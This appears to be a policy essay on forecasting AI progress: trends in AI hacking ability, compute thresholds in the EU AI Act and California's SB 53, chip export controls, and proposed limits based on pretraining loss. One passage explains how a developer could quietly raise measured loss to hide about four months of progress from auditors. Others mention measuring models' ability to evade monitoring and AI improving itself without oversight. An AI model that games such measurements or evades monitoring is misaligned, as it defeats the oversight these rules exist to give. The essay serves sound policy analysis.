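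The services' own interests were a motive alongside caution. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and note that these supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force, which operated American bombers and long-range missiles, consistently gave the highest Soviet figures. A forecaster whose budget depends on the size of a threat has a reason to overestimate it, even if the forecaster is sincere.

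Planning for the worst also does not reliably prevent surprise. According to the 1949 State Department note, military planners "place a premium on being safe", so the analysts assumed that Soviet scientists would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. Their earliest date was still ten months too late. A safety margin helps with known uncertainties, but the analysts had misjudged how far the Soviet programme had already progressed.

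### Scoring old forecasts

The forecasts about the bomb and the missile gap are famous because they failed, so they don't show how often military forecasts fail. To get a fairer sample, Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020 (a few referred to 2025). Their five sources included a think-tank report, an Army study and an adventure novel by an intelligence officer. They excluded vague statements, purely naval or air technologies, and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which left 81 forecasts. One was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets.

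Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with four to ten of them judging each forecast. A technology counted as available if any advanced country had tested a complete system, used one even experimentally, or offered one for sale. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti settled on the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the most knowledgeable judges and to clear published evidence.

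| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score | 0.76 |
| Forecasts at least half true | 81% |
| Forecasts that pointed to a promising line of research | 89% |
| Average score, information technologies | 0.87 |
| Average score, physical technologies | 0.65 |

Forecasts scored 0.95 for sensors, 0.94 for cyber and electronic warfare, and only 0.50 for weapons fired at visible targets. A 2002 study of forecasts made in 1967 found a similar difference and suggested that computing and communications were easier to forecast because their steady trends were already visible.

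The scores are encouraging, but the test was lenient about timing. A technology that arrived in 2005 counted the same as one that arrived in 2018. By that rule, a forecast that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb by mid-1953 would count as true, although it was the basis of a famous intelligence failure. So would a forecast that it would have working ICBMs by mid-1961, whether it had four missiles or 200. Another study, which required the predicted date to be roughly right, found that only 14% of technology forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. The scoring rule probably explains much of the gap between 14% and 76%.

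Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible, if research succeeds" into "will be available", which could make cautious forecasters look worse than they were. More seriously, as they acknowledge, they counted only technologies somebody had predicted. A forecaster who listed ten obvious technologies and missed the one that decided a war would get a perfect score. All the judges worked for the Army, and some may have been generous about research their employer had funded.

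### AI and the trend in hacking

AI is an information technology, the kind whose forecasts scored well, but it improves too fast for a 20-year plan. In November 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. These rates equal 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold growth a year. Over the 20 years of a weapons programme, the two forecasts would differ by a factor of about two million, so neither is useful for planning one.

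Some official projections give only a direction. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking tools out of hostile hands. That is a reasonable assumption for a defender, but it isn't enough to decide how much to spend or by when.

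Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, tested the numerical forecasts. Both it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even AISI's faster trend. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called Mythos a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measured the size of the step by combining about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and extending the straight line that scores had followed since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

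A defender who relied on the line would have expected this level of ability around November 2026. Seven months of progress at AISI's two doubling times is a factor of 1.8 or 2.8, though AISI and Epoch AI measure ability differently. Seven months matters a great deal to someone who has to repair software before an attacker gets in, even if it hardly matters in designing a warship.

The index mostly covers exploitation, turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organizations was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for flaws, so part of the rise came from more searching. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, tried Mythos, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch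 AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's clearer advantage was judging which ones were real and serious.

Governments reacted before most of this evidence was available. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the danger, and by early May the White House was considering rules on the release of new models. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that month that many security specialists were calmer and that some thought the response overblown. The case is only partly comparable to the missile gap, because analysts in 1960 inferred missiles from a factory they could not find, while testers in 2026 had measured what Mythos could do. But the number of attacks also depends on who has the model and what they choose to do with it. A benchmark can't measure that,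 just as a factory's capacity could not reveal Khrushchev's plans.

AISI could not say whether the models marked a new trend or a one-time jump. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was roughly on trend after allowing for its larger size and the time since earlier models. In his view, the real break was that developers could again train larger models. If so, a forecaster should watch the size of training runs as well as test scores. Two companies' models beat the trend within weeks of each other, which makes a quirk of one company a less likely explanation but doesn't show that the faster rate will last.

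A defender can plan by applying the formula for u and v to Epoch AI's interval. The median is seven months ahead of trend, with about a 5% chance that the true figure is more than 13. Someone who thinks each month of being late is 19 times as bad as a month of being early should prepare for 13. An agency that publishes such a figure should also give the median and say what evidence would lower both. That evidence is incomplete for a rival country's AI, because satellites can photograph data centers, as they once photographed launch sites, but the rival can keep its best model secret, as GCHQ did with its cryptography.

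## How governments and developers write projections into rules

Lawmakers who regulate AI models above a certain amount of training compute are forecasting that compute will still indicate what a model can do years later. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that governments in the United States, Europe, Britain and China were largely making this assumption just as developers began to rely more on reasoning at answer time. Caputo also saw growing evidence that progress from pretraining was stalling. That claim now looks wrong, since Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. The point about reasoning has held up, because a model that thinks for longer before answering can do more without any extra training compute.

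### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 took. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

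The United States also had a national threshold, from October 2023 to January 2025. The *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, until President Trump revoked it.

| Rule | Threshold | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The European Commission can amend it |
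| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | A state department recommends changes every year, and the legislature decides |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The Commerce Department could redefine it |

The drafters knew these thresholds would go out of date. The AI Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend its threshold, and California's first recommendations on whether to update its own are due by January 1, 2027.

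They may be overdue. If McCandlish's compute totals for the Claude models of 2026 include the later training stages, most of those models fall below California's threshold, although some were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic still has duties under the law if it has trained even one model above the threshold. Such models are more likely to qualify in Europe, where the threshold is lower and more compute counts toward it, including the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

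### How fast a threshold erodes

If the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every T months, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

T × log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 × T

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a capability that needed 10²⁵ FLOP would need 10²⁴ after about 27 months. Estimates of catch-up progress give much shorter times.

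| Yearly fall in required compute | Time to fall tenfold | Compute needed after three years, starting from 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 months | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 27 months | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

Catch-up progress is the right kind of measure here because the concern is whether anyone can reach a dangerous ability cheaply, including by training on a better model's outputs. But the highest rates can't last for three years at one level of capability. The highest implies a training run of 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which costs about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. Nobody is close to training a model like GPT-4 for that; nanochat costs nearly as much and only matches GPT-2. Even the 16-fold rate implies a cost of about $5,000, which also seems far too low. The fast rates probably describe the first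 months after a leading model appears, when its developer has used more compute than necessary and others can copy it. Over several years, I expect erosion closer to the slower rates.

Even slow efficiency gains can erode a compute threshold before its rules take effect. EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, and the duties tied to it took effect 20 months later. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would by then have been enough to match a 10²⁵ FLOP model from December 2023.

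### What a threshold is for

Defenders of thresholds reply that compute was meant only as a first filter. Regulators can't test every model closely, and developers can calculate training compute before a run begins, when there is no model to test yet. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Regulators can update the threshold as the technology changes. The AI Act is more flexible still, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its test scores or number of users, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk.

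That is a good defence of using compute to find the largest developers, but it works less well for finding every model with a dangerous ability, because the two aims require moving the threshold in opposite directions. A regulator must lower the threshold as algorithms improve to track a fixed level of ability, but raise it as training runs grow to keep singling out the largest developers. If the threshold starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, and the largest runs grow 4-fold a year, then after three years the threshold would be 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP for tracking ability and 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for finding the largest developers, about a 1,450-fold difference.

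Raising the compute threshold on a schedule would also be a mistake. If a regulator had done so since December 2023, most of the Claude models of 2026 would now fall below it. California's revenue test identifies large companies more directly, and better algorithms don't make it less effective. Neither test would identify a small group that copies a leading model cheaply.

### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has tightened and loosened the rules several times. These controls also began with fixed numerical limits, including one on how fast chips could exchange data. Nvidia responded by selling the H800, a version with slower connections, and DeepSeek later trained V3 on it. In October 2023, the government extended the controls to cover such chips.

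How long such controls delay a rival depends largely on whether efficiency gains need large amounts of compute. For example, a developer might be unable to expand its largest training run, while a capability currently needs ten times that run's compute.

| Assumption about efficiency | Yearly gain without more compute | Time to reach the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Gains are the same at every scale | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
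| Gains come mostly from scale-dependent improvements | 1.3-fold | About 9 years |
| The developer can also copy leading models | 16-fold | 10 months |

Scale dependence also widens the gap between developers at any given time. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and Transformers implies an exponent of 0.35. With that exponent, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has about 1/22 of the leader's effective compute.

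The evidence for the middle row is mostly about the past. Gundlach and colleagues found almost no scale dependence among the changes made to Transformers after 2017, and a rival in China already has the Transformer. Some studies of mixture-of-experts models do find an advantage that grows with compute, so it is still unclear whether gains from current methods depend on scale. No real rival has a fixed supply of compute, since it can buy domestic chips, smuggle foreign ones or rent them abroad. Chip controls are therefore likely to cause a delay of uncertain length, which will be shorter if leading developers can't stop others from training on their models' outputs.

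### Official scenarios

Governments can use scenarios instead of a single-number forecast. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, has described four scenarios for the years to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes three plausible outcomes, in which progress levels off, continues at its current rate, or speeds up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research.

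This allows for sudden change better than a single trend line does, but "continues" is ambiguous. The longest time horizon was about five hours in late November 2025. At the long-run rate that METR estimated in early 2025, doubling every seven months, it would reach about 2,100 hours by the end of 2030, or roughly a working year. At the more recent rate, doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 630,000 hours, or some 300 working years. A government that prepares for progress to continue has to decide which rate it means, and the second looks more like what most people would call acceleration.

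Governments also can't tell from scenarios when to act. The international report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may choose measures that prove useless, while those who wait for strong evidence may act too late. One response is a rule that takes effect only when a measurement reaches a stated level. Governments can write such a rule without forecasting the date, but they need a measurement that people trust.

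### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic has a rule of this kind for its own research. The threshold is reached when AI doubles the pace of progress, so that the company makes two years' worth of progress in one year. In August 2026, Anthropic thought it had not yet crossed this threshold, while METR thought it plausibly had.

Both views could be reasonable, because the speed-up can't be measured precisely enough to tell whether it has crossed a threshold of exactly two. METR later estimated the overall speed-up at 1.9, but given the uncertainty in that estimate, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. AI may also have caused only part of that speed-up.

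The choice of baseline matters too. If the pace rises by half every year and the company compares each year with the one before, it never crosses the threshold, even though the pace more than doubles in two years. A fixed baseline avoids this, but old test scores become harder to compare with new ones.

A better rule would specify the baseline, the causes that count and the response to an uncertain result. For example, it could require the company to act once an outside evaluator estimates at least a 25% chance that AI has doubled the pace, because waiting for near-certainty would delay the warning.

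### Limits based on loss

In the more ambitious proposal that accompanied OpenAI's loss record, Pachocki calls on developers to adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

A loss limit solves much of the erosion problem. Better data and better algorithms lower the loss, so a developer that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute gains no extra room under the limit. For this reason, the pseudonymous Tenobrus, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks loss is a much better basis than compute, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure. Ajeya Cotra calls loss a natural measure for setting limits. Developers can also use scaling laws to estimate the loss before an expensive run starts, and Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss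 to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself names. Losses are hard to compare between companies. A given loss doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability. The measure misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. Larsen and his co-authors, of the AI Futures Project, think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set that would make losses comparable. They are less worried about where to put the limit, because they want a slowdown now.

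Larsen and colleagues worry more about progress that continues while the limit is in force. Developers could keep inventing better methods without using them in a large run, and others could steal those methods. If the limit lasts a year while efficiency rises 3-fold and the stock of chips 4-fold, a company that then trains with all its chips has 12 times the effective compute of its last model. Outsiders would see no progress for a year and then an apparent jump. Larsen and colleagues note that almost every way of slowing AI has this drawback, and that a temporary limit still gains time. Lifting the limit gradually would reduce the jump, and they would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms.

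### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan welcomed the proposal on December 4 but raised three objections to relying on loss (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). The most serious is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

If leading companies resemble the developers of the open models that Ivanov studied, freezing loss would slow progress by only about half, and by less if the companies moved staff and chips into reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough that later training alone could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could probably build still smarter AI despite the limit.

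Kaplan's second objection is that developers could very easily evade the limit by changing their training in a way that worsens the measured loss without making the model less capable. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable.

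A milder trick would be harder to notice in a chart. Suppose a developer makes its model set aside 5% of its probability at every position and spread it across the whole vocabulary. The model still ranks the likely tokens in the same order, but its probability for each correct one falls to about 95% of what it was, so the loss rises by

−ln 0.95 ≈ 0.051

At OpenAI's rate since February 2026, that hides about four months of progress, and the developer can remove the change afterwards. An auditor who read the code would catch this one. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to inspect training algorithms and data, and to retrain models briefly to bring out hidden ability. They concede that some cases would be unclear, such as when a company switches to a new tokenizer or trains its model to predict several tokens at once.

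The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone will lead companies to put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of AI behaving in ways people did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds that, in Anthropic's view, companies could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Anthropic knows these risks well because it relies heavily on reinforcement learning, but it might also lose more from a limit that covered it.

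Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is closest to his main worry, AI improving itself without human oversight. It is also the hardest to measure, as the dispute over AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up shows. Capability scores are easier to obtain, but only once a model exists, so they can't prevent a training run that should not have started.

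The measures therefore suit different decisions. Loss could govern whether a developer starts a large pretraining run, and tests of capability and evasion could govern whether it then uses or releases the model. A company would find it harder to game all of these measures than to game loss alone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing some of the necessary data, namely AI's share of AI research, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans for embedded outside evaluators to monitor such numbers.

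Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit, even in the form Pachocki proposed, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki did not say who that would be. They expect people to notice blatant cheating and to improve the standard over time. Their position seems right if companies treat the limit as a first step, but much less so if it becomes a reason to delay rules on reinforcement learning.

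### The White House accord

The companies already have one agreement that could lead to common measurements. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Developers should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and biological and chemical weapons. An internal team should check that these controls work, an independent outside evaluator should assess them, and a board committee should oversee the whole system.

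The accord commits developers to monitor capabilities, but Mascellino mentions no metric, no level that would trigger a response and no duty to publish results. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the accord deliberately light-touch and its reference to future laws vague. Amodei signed it but described it to reporters as only "a start".

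The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested using that commitment to discuss limits on loss. Before agreeing on any limit, the companies could start by publishing each new model's loss on a fixed private test set, along with its capability scores. Mowshowitz wants all leading developers to publish their models' losses, even if the numbers can't yet be compared between companies, because the change over time in each company's own models matters most at first.
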